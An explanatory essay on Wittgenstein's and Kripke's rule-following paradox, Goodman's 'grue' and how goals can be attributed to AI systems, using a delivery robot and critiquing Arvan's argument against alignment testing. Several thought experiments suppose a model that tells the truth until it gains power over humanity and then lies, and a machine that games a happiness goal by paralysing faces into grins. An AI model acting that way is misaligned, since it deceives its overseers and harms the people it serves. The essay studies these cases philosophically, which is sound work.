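# The rule-following paradox, radical interpretation and the attribution of goals to AI

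## What does it mean to say that any behaviour fits any goal?

A goal attribution is a claim that a system aims at a certain outcome. People make such claims about each other (she is running because she wants to catch the bus), about dogs and, more hesitantly, about machines. These attributions matter in AI safety research because knowing what a system aims at helps engineers predict what it will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats an AI system's goals as the counterpart of human desires and its models of the world as the counterpart of beliefs. Confusing the two would be a serious mistake, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is a war. None of this requires a mind, since on Chalmers's broad usage even a thermostat plausibly has the goal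 that the temperature be 70 degrees.

The same behaviour fits many goals. In the worst case it fits every goal, and then attributing a goal conveys no information.

Suppose a delivery robot has carried parcels from a depot to houses around a town for two years, and each parcel has reached the right door. Most people would say that the robot wants to deliver parcels, or at least that delivering parcels is its goal.

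### A reward for doing whatever it does

Computer scientists split this description into a policy and a goal. The robot's policy is the complete mapping from what it observes to what it does, so it includes a move for every street scene, battery level and address label that the sensors could register. Two years of deliveries reveal only part of it. Computer scientists represent the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, or as a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome to represent how much it is desired. Attributing a goal to the robot means proposing such a function and claiming that the robot picks its actions so as to score well on it.

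Finding a function on which the robot scores well turns out to be far too easy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write down one that works for any policy whatever. Let π(s) stand for the action that the policy contains for situation s. Then set

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and R(s, a) = 0 for every other action.

The reward function R gives 1 for whatever move the robot makes at each corner and 0 for every other move. At the corner by the bakery the robot turns left, so R gives 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, going straight on or reversing. An agent that always takes the action with the highest reward under R does exactly what the robot does, and over a trip of a hundred moves it collects 100, the maximum possible.

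The same recipe works for behaviour other than delivering parcels. A robot that drove every parcel into the canal would also maximise a reward function of the same form. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* mentions a creature that just twitches on the ground, and some utility function fits that behaviour too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) extends the point to a stone that supposedly craves cheese. Because the stone cannot move, staying put is the best it can do to get cheese, so its behaviour fits that goal perfectly.

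This leads to the vacuity objection. If every possible behaviour maximises some reward function, then saying that a system maximises a reward function excludes no behaviour and is uninformative. The objection applies to a well-known argument that sufficiently capable AI systems will maximise expected utility (the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) and will therefore be dangerous. The twitching creature maximises expected utility too, so any danger must come from the particular utility function a system has, not from its having one.

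The function R does exclude some behaviour, such as turning right at the bakery, but it matters how R was built. Suppose an analyst builds it from the two-year record alone, with a 1 for each action the robot took and a 0 for all others. If roadworks then force the robot into a street it has never used, every option there scores 0, so R can't be used to predict which way the robot will go. If the analyst somehow has the complete policy, R does contain the right move for the new street, but only because the analyst copied it from the policy. The explanation is still circular. The robot turned left at the bakery because turning left there scores 1, and turning left there scores 1 because the robot turns left there. If the goal is instead "deliver parcels", anyone with the address and a map can work out that the robot will look for a detour, without ever having seen it take one.

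MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* when they tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. They compare predictions of its choices based on the hypothesis that it pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence with predictions based on pure chance. A mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side, scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it always goes towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so four times in five, and 0 if it chooses at random. But if the utility function can range over the mouse's own movements, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the trivial reward is then allowed. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text output would therefore give little insight. They avoid the problem by considering utility functions over other things,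 such as whether the mouse ends up with the cheese.

For the robot, that would mean considering only utility functions over where the parcels are. No such function can reward a left turn at the bakery for its own sake, and a robot that twitched in the depot would score low on all of them, since almost any aimless movement leaves the parcels where they were. This answers the crudest form of the vacuity objection. But somebody has to choose what goals may be about, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that a system can score misleadingly low when nobody thought to measure what it is pursuing. Many goals also remain possible, because many different utility functions over parcel locations fit two years of deliveries to people's doors.

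### Three kinds of rival goal

The model for hypotheses like these comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald that anyone has examined so far was green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald on record is then grue as well as green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that the record confirms "all emeralds are grue" to exactly the same degree as "all emeralds are green", although the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald found after the date. (No emerald has to change colour for this.) The date in its definition is not a good reason to reject "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", and nothing in the logic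 of the two vocabularies favours ours. There are infinitely many such words. Goodman's own answer appealed to people's habits rather than to any fact about emeralds. He said that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions.

Goals of this kind are easy to make up. The robot's past behaviour supports the goal "bring parcels to the door until the end of 2030, and to the canal from then on" as well as it supports plain delivery. But the alternatives to "it wants to deliver parcels" do not all cause the same problem. They differ in the situations, if any, in which they would make the robot act differently.

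An *untested rival* fits all the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some situation the system could meet. The canal goal is one, and we can test it by waiting. A less contrived example is "put parcels in front of a camera". If every house on the robot's rounds happens to have a doorbell camera, this goal fits the robot's behaviour as well as "bring parcels to the door" does. We could tell the two apart by sending the robot to a house whose only camera is on the garden shed. Rajcic and Søgaard ask similar questions about the mouse, such as whether it would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later.

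For example, in one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues took a small grid world with a goal region along two of its edges and computed the best policy for regions of different sizes. As the region grew, the policy looked less directed at it, because so many other policies would also have done well. But it still looked strongly directed at the nearest goal squares, because it headed there. Starting a run beside one of the farther goal squares would be the natural way to check whether the policy was directed at the whole region or only at the squares it had been reaching.

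More observation helps rule out untested rival goals, but it does not leave only one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that, even if we assume a system is competent, its past behaviour only narrows what it will do in a new environment to a range of possibilities.

An *unreachable rival* differs from the proposed goal only in situations the system could never meet or process. Suppose the robot can read addresses of up to 500 characters, and the rival goal is to bring parcels to the door unless the address is more than a million characters long, in which case the parcel belongs in the canal. The robot cannot take in such an address, so nothing it does on any test will favour one goal over the other. The example follows the pattern of the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quaddition", an invented function that matches addition for small numbers and gives 5 otherwise. In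 one version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes, the two functions differ only at numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add them. The difference between the robot's two possible goals can never show while it has its present memory, so it may be reasonable to ignore it for this robot. But if its makers give the same goal to a machine that can read longer addresses, the two goals may become untested rivals.

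A *behaviourally equivalent rival* is a different goal that, paired with suitable beliefs or a suitable way of planning, produces the same behaviour in every situation. Suppose the robot wants to annoy householders and believes, whatever its sensors register, that only a parcel at the door annoys them. It will still deliver parcels in the same way, detours included, and no arrangement of streets and houses will reveal its different goal.

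Changing the assumed way of planning can also make the same behaviour fit a different goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. If D is a reward for delivering parcels and p is the planner of a sensible robot, then p(D) is the policy of delivering parcels. A contrary planner, −p, treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative. Given −D, a reward for keeping parcels away from doors, −p produces p(D) because the two minus signs cancel. The robot's deliveries therefore fit the goal of preventing deliveries equally well, if its planner consistently acts against its goal.

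They also describe a planner that ignores the reward function altogether and outputs the observed policy regardless. With that planner in the picture, any reward function at all is compatible with what the robot does. Here is the strict sense in which any behaviour fits any goal. The trivial reward established only that any behaviour fits *some* goal, and a dull one at that. Leave the planner open as well, and parcels, canals and cheese are all candidates. (Merely doubling every reward, or adding 3 to each, does not produce a rival, since the robot's order of preference stays the same.)

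Armstrong and Mindermann stress that watching the robot in more environments need not help against rivals of this kind. In practice, people often rely on an assumption about the planner. Classical inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring rewards from behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is optimal, which *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) counts as a weakness. When a dog is near an unattended dinner, we have a fair idea of what it wants, so we can use its beliefs about the food to predict what it will do. But according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), language models' goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, which leaves attribution "very underdetermined".

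### Finding out the goal, and what makes it the goal

We can ask how to find out which goal the robot has (the evidential question) or what makes it true that the robot has one goal and not another (the constitutive question). Someone can have an answer to one without having an answer to the other. Most people can tell that a friend wants coffee without having a theory of what wanting consists in. Someone might also be sure that a goal is a certain pattern in a system's circuits but have no instrument that can read the circuits.

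Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, separated the question of what determines a person's attitudes and meanings from the question of how anyone could discover them. The interpreter in his paper has to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, and starts with every physical fact about Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles. Lewis did not suppose that a real investigator could know all this. He used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?" Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, read him the same way. Kripke uses a similar device in his argument about quaddition. His sceptic grants a person faultless access to everything about their own mind and behaviour, so that ignorance cannot explain a failure to find the fact that settles what they meant.

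With untested rivals, the urgent question is usually how to find out which goal the robot has. Whether it would head for the camera on the shed has an answer on almost any view of what goals are, and someone can go and look. With unreachable and behaviourally equivalent rivals, behaviour cannot settle which goal the robot has, so it begins to matter what would make an answer right. If having a goal is purely a matter of behaviour, the robot that wants to annoy people and the robot that wants to deliver parcels do not differ at all. If it depends on inner machinery, they may well differ, and an engineer who could interpret that machinery might discover which was which.

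There may be no answer to the question of which goal, among those that fit its behaviour, a system has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives an everyday example involving belief. I get to the office without my keycard and say that I left it at home. My belief may not specify whether I left it on the bed, in the cupboard, on some flat surface or in a coat pocket, but it is still true that I believe the card is at home. Goals could also be definite only down to a certain level of detail.

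Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all. Most of their questions about the cheese don't support that conclusion. We can find out whether the mouse would chase a replacement piece by replacing the piece, so questions like this show only that the mouse needs more tests. Their case is stronger when they ask what counts as wanting cheese, because no experiment on mice will decide whether a mouse wants cheese if it wants cheese with olives but never cheese on its own.

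Philosophers of language and mind met this problem first because they, too, had to infer from limited behaviour something that goes beyond it. A speaker has used the word "plus" for only finitely many sums, yet its meaning ought to cover all of them. An observer can see a stranger's movements but not the beliefs and desires behind them, which produce those movements only in combination. Donald Davidson and Lewis made this second problem famous in the 1970s as radical interpretation, and Chalmers presents it as the human version of what researchers now attempt with AI systems.

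## What is the rule-following paradox, and does it carry over from rules to goals?

In section 201 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because with enough ingenuity we can make any one accord with the rule. We could also make any course of action conflict with the rule, so "accord" and "conflict" would no longer mark a difference. If we replace "rule" with "goal", the paradox comes close to the vacuity objection.

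Kripke built his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) around this remark. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes his warning that he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke, as it presented a problem for him". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he developed from Wittgenstein's text. Philosophers often credit both to a composite figure, "Kripkenstein".

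### The argument about 68 + 57

You have done only finitely many sums, so some numbers are larger than any you have added. Suppose 57 is one of them. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have said 5.

The sceptic has no quarrel with your arithmetic, and agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. His claim is about what you have been using the word "plus" for. There is another function, quaddition, which Kripke wrote with a circled plus sign:

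x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise.

Every answer you have given to a "plus" question is also correct for quaddition. So perhaps you have always meant quus by "plus". In that case, your answer of 125 was a mistake, and the answer that fits your past meaning is 5.

Kripke calls this suggestion wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks you to say which. Unlike ordinary sceptics, who point to weaknesses in our evidence, he lets you cite anything you have ever done, thought or felt, and assumes you remember it all perfectly. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, explains the strategy. We identify the kinds of facts that could settle the question, imagine that we know all of them, and see whether we can then justify one answer over the others. If we still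 can't, we conclude that no fact settles it.

The University of Notre Dame's *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that if you meant plus rather than quus, some fact about you determines that you did. The second is that there is no such fact. It follows that you did not mean plus. The first premise is hard to deny, since people could have used "+" for quaddition, and something must distinguish us from them. Nearly all the supporting argument is for the second premise.

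The sceptic needs you to understand his question, so he has to grant for the moment that your words now mean what they seem to mean, and he asks only what you meant in the past. Wright shows that this concession is temporary. Tomorrow you will be able to recall everything that is true of you today, and if none of it fixes what you meant today, then no fact fixes it today either.

The natural reply to the sceptic, that you learned a rule and not a list of sums, fails because the sceptic can reinterpret the words in the rule. Suppose the rule for adding two numbers is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. By "count" you may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that any heap made by joining two heaps, at least one of which has 57 or more marbles, quounts to 5. The method people learn at school has the same problem, because it relies on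 further symbols that the sceptic can also reinterpret. Many people also mean addition by "plus" without being able to state a method for it.

Wright runs the same regress with colours. Suppose the sceptic says that by "green" you used to mean grue, and you remember once thinking that an object never has to change colour to stay "green". That thought excludes grue only if by "colour" you meant colour, and the sceptic can say that you meant "schmolor", which covers grue and its relatives just as "colour" covers green and blue. Only a general thought can apply to all the cases you have never considered, and every general thought needs the kind of interpretation the sceptic is questioning.

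Kripke also looks for the fact elsewhere in the mind. Meaning plus might have a special feel, which you notice by introspection, like a headache. But nothing about a feeling makes 125 right and 5 wrong, and you would still have to remember which meaning the feeling went with. A mental picture doesn't help either, since you can apply it in more than one way. Some philosophers hold that meanings are abstract objects that the mind grasps, but the sceptic will then ask what makes it true that you grasped the one for addition and not the one for quaddition. Meaning plus might instead be a basic state of mind, not composed of anything simpler, but Kripke finds it mysterious how a finite state of a finite mind could contain the right answer to infinitely many sums. He also rejects three candidates that need longer discussion: the answers you would give if asked, the greater simplicity of addition,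 and the possibility that you are a machine that adds.

So the sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word, and that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". Kripke thought this "insane and intolerable", and the solution he developed on Wittgenstein's behalf tries to preserve ordinary talk of meaning without finding the missing fact. Boghossian (1989) observes in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that the argument works by elimination, so it succeeds only if its list of candidates is complete. Even if the list includes every physical and behavioural candidate, a less drastic conclusion may follow. Boghossian takes the argument to show that facts about meaning cannot be reduced to physical or behavioural facts, which leaves open that there are facts about meaning.

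### Two conditions on an answer

According to Kripke, any fact that could satisfy the sceptic must make it true that you meant plus and not quus, and must also show what justifies you in answering 125.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first the extensionality condition. If the fact that you mean addition by "+" consists in some other fact about you, that other fact must determine that 4 is the correct answer to 2 + 2, that 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57, and likewise for every other sum. For "green", it must separate the things the word correctly applies to from everything else. Hardly anyone disputes this condition, since a word you could never apply incorrectly would be meaningless.

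Philosophers usually call the second the normativity condition, and they have argued about it for forty years. Kripke wrote that if you mean addition by "+", the point is not that you *will* answer 125 but that you *should*. In 1989 Boghossian read this as a modest claim. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and to nothing else, and "the normativity of meaning" was just a new name for that familiar fact. He later found the name misleading, in *Is Meaning Normative?*. If you mean addition by "+" but want to deceive someone about a bill, it is not true that you should say 125. You should say it if you want to tell the truth, but facts that nobody considers normative can support the same kind of "should". For example, if it is raining and you want to stay dry, you should take an umbrella.

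Defenders of a stronger view reply that speakers do have a duty to apply words correctly, which other considerations can outweigh. Their opponents imagine a conversation in which neither party cares whether what they say is true. The speakers seem to have no such duty, even though nothing seems to be outweighing it. The defenders insist that the duty exists and that breaking it is just not very serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009, revised 2022) finds little consensus. Many of Kripke's critics may have been attacking a claim he never made, since he told a seminar in 2021 that he had only ever had in mind a hypothetical "should", as in "you should take an umbrella if you want to stay dry".

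Boghossian now takes a middle position. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he compares a word's meaning to a musical score, which sets a standard for whether a performance is correct but doesn't oblige anyone to play the piece. On this view, calling a use of a word "correct" evaluates it without instructing anyone to use the word that way.

Other readers think that Kripke's second condition has little to do with duties. On one reading, what you mean must guide your answer, and you must be able to cite it to defend your answer. On another, the condition concerns self-knowledge. You were *sure* that 125 was right, so whatever made you mean plus must also explain how you could be sure. The choice of reading matters for goals, because the condition might carry over to them on one reading but not on another.

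### Delivering and quelivering

Now take the delivery robot, and suppose that in its two years of rounds no parcel has weighed as much as 20 kilograms. Its goal, we say, is to deliver parcels. The sceptic proposes that its goal is to *queliver* them:

to queliver a parcel is to take it to the door if it weighs less than 20 kilograms, and to put it in the canal otherwise.

Every delivery in the log was also a quelivery. The next morning a 25-kilogram parcel arrives, and the robot takes it to the door.

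The sceptic can still say that the robot was trying to queliver and made a mistake, just as he said that you had made a mistake when you gave the ordinary answer to 68 + 57. In the vocabulary of reward inference, he has paired the goal of quelivering with a planner that goes wrong whenever a parcel is heavy, and together they yield exactly the policy of a robot that delivers parcels competently. Testing the robot with heavy parcels therefore cannot refute Kripke's sceptic, though it would answer somebody who merely pointed out that we had not yet tried them.

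So the sceptic asks what makes it true that the robot's goal was delivery. As before, he lets the engineers cite the whole log, the contents of the robot's memory and the state of every circuit. They might find a line in its software that reads "take parcel to door". But what makes "door" in that line stand for doors? It might stand for *quoors*, where the quoor for a light parcel is the door and the quoor for a heavy one is the canal. A comment in the code that defines "door" would be more text, which could be reinterpreted in the same way. Boghossian (1989) makes the corresponding point about thought. If people think in an inner language, something must fix what its symbols stand for, just as with spoken words, and further thoughts can't do it without a regress. The engineers could answer that the line of software moves the wheels without anyone having to interpret it. Kripke had a separate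 argument against treating a machine's workings as the answer.

The last step is the same as in the original argument. Tomorrow's log will contain all of today's facts, so if nothing in the log fixes what the robot's goal was, nothing about the robot fixes what its goal is now.

This translation works because goals, like meanings, distinguish what fits them from what doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rule-following gives the example of a desire to smoke a particular cigar, a Bolivar Number 3, which smoking a Café Crème would not satisfy. Similarly, only some of the ways Wednesday could go would fulfil an intention to see a play that day. Boghossian points out that the sceptic's argument relies only on this feature, so it doesn't matter whether the thing that has the content is a word, a thought or something else. A parcel at the door satisfies the goal of delivering, and a heavy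 parcel at the door frustrates the goal of quelivering. The extensionality condition therefore carries over to goals, in that any fact that gives the robot one goal rather than the other must determine which outcomes satisfy that goal and which frustrate it.

But the paradox changes a little when we move from rules to goals. Every sum has exactly one right answer, but there may be no answer to whether a parcel left with a neighbour counts as delivered, just as there was none to exactly where I believed I had left my keycard. The fact we are looking for has to distinguish leaving a parcel at the door from leaving it in the canal, but it doesn't have to settle every borderline case.

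The words we use for a goal can also mislead us about what would satisfy it. In *Getting What You Want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who wants to drink milk but has no desire that spoiled milk would satisfy. Similarly, the robot might have a goal that it satisfies by bringing an undamaged parcel to the door but not by bringing a burning one.

A larger difference between rules and goals is that what an agent should do to reach a goal depends on its beliefs. Wright (2012) separates the question of how I can tell which rule I follow from the question of how I can tell what the rule requires of me here. If the rule is addition, arithmetic answers the second question. If the robot's goal is delivery, what it should do at the roadworks depends on where it believes the streets lead. A robot with a bad map may be trying to make a delivery and still turn the wrong way. So even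 a fact that fixed the appropriate move at every corner would leave the goal open, as with the robot that might want to annoy householders. This difficulty has no counterpart in Kripke's argument about quaddition.

### Must a goal justify anything?

On its strongest reading, the normativity condition requires an "ought" to follow from the mere fact that someone means something. Boghossian tests this on desire, using the example of Ebenezer, who wants Howard Dean to be the next president. His desire has a satisfaction condition, namely a Dean presidency, but it doesn't follow that anybody ought to do anything, or that Ebenezer ought to want something else if Dean loses. By contrast, if he believes both that Dean won and that Dean lost, something has gone wrong with his belief. Boghossian concludes that the norm comes from belief and not from content as such. If he is right, a robot can have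 the goal of delivering parcels even if there is nothing it ought to do.

Verdejo argues in *Norms for pure desire* that desires are subject to principles of coherence that parallel those for beliefs, including one about desiring consistently. Even if he is right, these principles would not help us determine whether a robot aims to deliver or to queliver, because a robot that always aims at either one is perfectly consistent.

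In one sense the robot ought to deliver parcels, but this "ought" comes from the purposes of its owners, who bought it to do that. A robot whose goal was to queliver would fail its owners every time it put a heavy parcel in the canal, but it would succeed by the standard of its own goal. Anyone who worries about what AI systems aim at needs to be able to describe that case, so our account of what it is for the robot to have a goal should not include the owners' "ought".

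Kripke's wording concerns justification more than duty. He says that without the right sort of fact, your answer of 125 is an unjustified leap in the dark. This is a reasonable worry for a person who can be asked for reasons and expects to be able to give them. But engineers who attribute a goal to a robot usually want to know why it turned left at the bakery and what it will do at the roadworks. Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, stresses that even with people, we attribute thoughts that cause and explain what they do. Similarly, the robot's goal can explain the left turn even if it doesn't justify it.

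A philosopher might object that explanations by goals differ from other causal explanations because they cite an agent's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rule-following quotes Jason Bridges, who thinks the paradox belongs to the philosophy of this kind of explanation. On such a view, a goal explains the robot's left turn only if it helps make the turn reasonable. This seems right, but the requirement is easy to meet. The turn is reasonable in light of the goal if, given the robot's map, it brings the parcel closer to the door, so a satisfaction condition and some beliefs about streets are enough.

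More of the demand for guidance carries over from rules to goals. Wright distinguishes between fitting your behaviour to a rule and behaving in a way that the rule merely happens to describe. The stone that supposedly craves cheese behaves in a way that its goal describes, but nobody thinks the craving keeps it in place. For a goal to explain a system's behaviour, having the goal must make some difference to what the system does. This demand is causal, though, and a mechanism could meet it without justifying anything.

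### Must a machine know its own goal?

People normally know what they intend without working it out. Wright notes that if you tell someone that you intend to go home, the question "How do you know?" makes little sense. A theory of human meaning is therefore a poor one if it implies that you had to study your own behaviour to discover what you meant by "plus". Goals, in the broad sense in which a thermostat has one, don't require this kind of self-knowledge. A thermostat has no opinion about its goal, and people are sometimes wrong about theirs. Some AI systems can produce statements about their goals, but a system could have a goal and misreport it. So the self-knowledge version of the second condition doesn't apply to goals either.

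This takes away one of the best replies to the sceptic, which is Wright's. Kripke had asked how a finite state could cover endlessly many cases and still be something you know directly. Wright answers that ordinary intentions do both. Suppose I intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses on my land. I know this without inferring it, and it covers every possible trespasser, including those I have never imagined. When the sceptic asks what I used to mean by "green", I can simply recall my intention. He can object that I haven't derived it from any other fact, but that objection works only if knowledge of meaning has to rest on inference, which he hasn't shown. Wright compares him to a sceptic who won't let you simply remember that you saw rain yesterday, and makes you prove it from damp ground and newspaper reports.

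Engineers cannot simply recall the robot's goal. They have to infer it from the robot's behaviour or workings, and so does the robot, unless it has some special access to its own goal. Wright says that the sceptic's method is appropriate, if ever, only where knowledge is essentially inferential, and knowledge of a machine's goals seems to be of that kind. The sceptic's demand for a fact from which the goal follows is therefore fairer in the robot's case than for the people Kripke was writing about.

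### Which of Kripke's objections remain

The first objection to fail for goals is the one Kripke regarded as fundamental. He held that what you mean cannot consist in what you would answer, because facts about what you would do are descriptive and meaning is normative. If no "should" follows from having a goal, this is no reason to deny that the robot's goal consists in what it would do. Two related objections fail with it: that what you would answer doesn't justify your answering it, and that you don't consult facts about what you would do when you decide what to say.

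For goals, the first condition can hold without the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against separating the two sharply, on the ground that a word would have no specific meaning without a difference between correct and incorrect use. But the difference between success and failure gives a goal its specific content, and that difference belongs to the first condition. A robot that drops a parcel has failed by the standard of its goal even if it has done nothing it ought not to do.

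That is also why Kripke's objection from error remains. Suppose the robot skids on ice every January and sends a few parcels into the canal. If its goal were whatever it would bring about, then sending those parcels into the canal would be part of its goal, and it could never fail. Philosophers often discuss this objection together with normativity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on normativity treats it as a separate problem, because a theory can leave no room for mistakes whether or not mistakes break any duty. The objection from finitude also remains, because facts about what the robot would do cannot rule out a rival goal that differs only in cases the robot could never reach, such as addresses a million characters long.

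The regress of interpretations carries over for the same reason. It concerns what an instruction picks out, and the sceptic can raise it about "take parcel to door" without mentioning justification. A general version threatens even a theory that handles error and finitude. Suppose somebody finds a principle that starts from facts about the robot, discounts its skids on ice, and yields the goal of delivering parcels. The sceptic can write down another principle that starts from the same facts and yields the goal of quelivering. Since both principles start from the same facts, he will ask what makes the first one right.

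## Does the paradox prove that testing cannot reveal an AI system's goals?

Even a complete record of the robot's behaviour would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic. Engineers have a more ordinary problem, because their record is never complete. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article for Scientific American, argues that this alone defeats AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, calls alignment "a fool's errand" and says he proved this in a paper for the journal *AI & Society*, which draws on Goodman's "grue" and Kripke's paradox.

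### Arvan's argument

Arvan compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Everything observed before that date fits both functions. The date has now passed without a takeover, but the same comparison can be made with a later date.

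The general argument goes like this:

1. Whether a language model is aligned depends on what it would do in a practically infinite number of situations.
2. Researchers can observe it in only a tiny fraction of them.
3. For every aligned function that fits their observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit equally well, because they differ from the aligned one only after some later time or event.
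4. Observations that fit two functions equally well give no reason to believe that the model has learned one and not the other.
5. So researchers can never have good reason to believe that a model has learned an aligned function.

Arvan applies the second premise to research on models' inner workings as well as to tests of their outputs, since researchers can study those workings only in situations they can safely set up. No safety test has shown what a model does once it really has power over people. Arvan doesn't state the fourth premise, but his conclusion doesn't follow without it. He also claims that however much evidence we collect, misalignment remains vastly more probable than alignment.

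The misaligned functions in this argument differ from the aligned one in untested cases, so anyone who knew the model's complete policy could tell them apart. The argument is therefore about how we could find out what a model has learned, and it resembles Goodman's problem about emeralds more than Kripke's about addition. Kripke's paradox at full strength would count against Arvan's argument, because if no fact settled which function a model had learned, a model that passed every test could not have a hidden misaligned function that the tests had missed.

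### Gravity, friends and probability

If the argument worked, it would also rule out a great deal of other knowledge. Every stone anyone has dropped fits the law of gravity, but it also fits a law under which gravity stops in 2030, or in 2031, or in any later year. A friend's twenty years of honesty fit the description "honest until she turns fifty" as well as they fit "honest". Arvan is right if he means only that we can never be certain what a model will do, but we can't be certain that a car's brakes will work either.

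Arvan does compare AI systems with people, concluding that we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only as we get it from each other, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But deterrence depends on knowing something about what someone wants. A fine deters people only if they will still want to keep their money tomorrow, and their past behaviour fits "wants to keep money until the next fine, and to lose it afterwards" as well as it fits "wants to keep money". If past behaviour does give us some reason to believe that people will go on wanting money, then the fourth premise is false, and tests of an AI system can also give us reasons for beliefs about its goals.

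Someone who accepts the argument could reply that gravity is a special case. Perhaps we can safely prefer simpler hypotheses about nature, while a learning algorithm can have complicated, unintended effects on what a model does when its circumstances change. This worry is reasonable, but anyone who raises it has given up the fourth premise, because they accept that one hypothesis can be more credible than another that fits the same observations. The disagreement is then about what kinds of function training tends to produce, which a general argument about infinitely many functions cannot settle.

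The fourth premise also conflicts with the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, Bayes' theorem. For two hypotheses A and B and evidence E, the rule gives

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B fit the evidence equally well, the fraction in the first pair of square brackets equals 1, so the evidence doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. They are then equally probable only if they were equally probable to begin with.

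This holds even if there are infinitely many rival hypotheses. Suppose that before the robot's first day at work we give a probability of 1/2,000 to "it delivers parcels until day 1 and puts them in the canal from that day on", 1/4,000 to the same hypothesis with day 2, 1/8,000 with day 3, and so on. There are infinitely many of these hypotheses, but their probabilities add up to only 1/1,000. After ten days without a parcel in the canal, we can rule out the first ten, and the rest have a combined probability of about one in a million.

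Misaligned functions may not even outnumber aligned ones. Suppose the robot has an endless series of deliveries to make, and can leave each parcel to the left of the doormat, to the right of it, or in the canal. The harmless sequences of choices, which never involve the canal, can be paired off one to one with the sequences that involve it at least once. By the standard way of comparing infinite sets, this means there are equally many of each.

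We could instead get Arvan's result about probability by treating every delivery as an independent three-way lottery. The chance of avoiding the canal n times in a row is then (2/3)^n, which is under 2% for ten deliveries and approaches zero as n grows. But on this assumption, the next parcel has a one in three chance of going into the canal even if the robot has already delivered a million parcels to the right door. The assumption makes it impossible to learn from experience about anything, so we can't use it to show that AI systems are especially hard to learn about.

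So the argument does not prove that testing fails, but it leaves open how probable the rivals are. The one-in-a-thousand figure was arbitrary, and a much higher one would be appropriate if there were a specific reason to expect the robot to use the canal.

Some arguments for limits on testing do not rely on grue-like functions. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers whether anyone could formally certify that a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. For simple neural networks this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. For systems that can run any program it is undecidable, so no method could always give the right answer. These results concern guarantees that cover every input, and engineers can have strong evidence about what a system will do without such a guarantee.

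### Instructions that permit too much

*Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (Badea and Artus, 2021) starts from Wittgenstein and reaches a more moderate conclusion. Its "interpretation problem" is that any rule or goal can be interpreted in an unlimited number of ways, so a clever machine may find a valid interpretation that we don't approve of. For example, a machine with the goal of making people happy might interpret this as making them smile, and then paralyse their faces into a grin.

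Badea and Artus illustrate the problem with American football. In the 1890s, players invented the "flying wedge", in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. The rules didn't prohibit it, and it was very effective. The sport banned it because it was dangerous and made the game a dull contest of strength. It conflicted with values such as skill and flair, which were not written into the rules. Badea and Artus doubt that a further rule could have captured those values, since a rule such as "always interpret the rules artistically" would also need interpreting.

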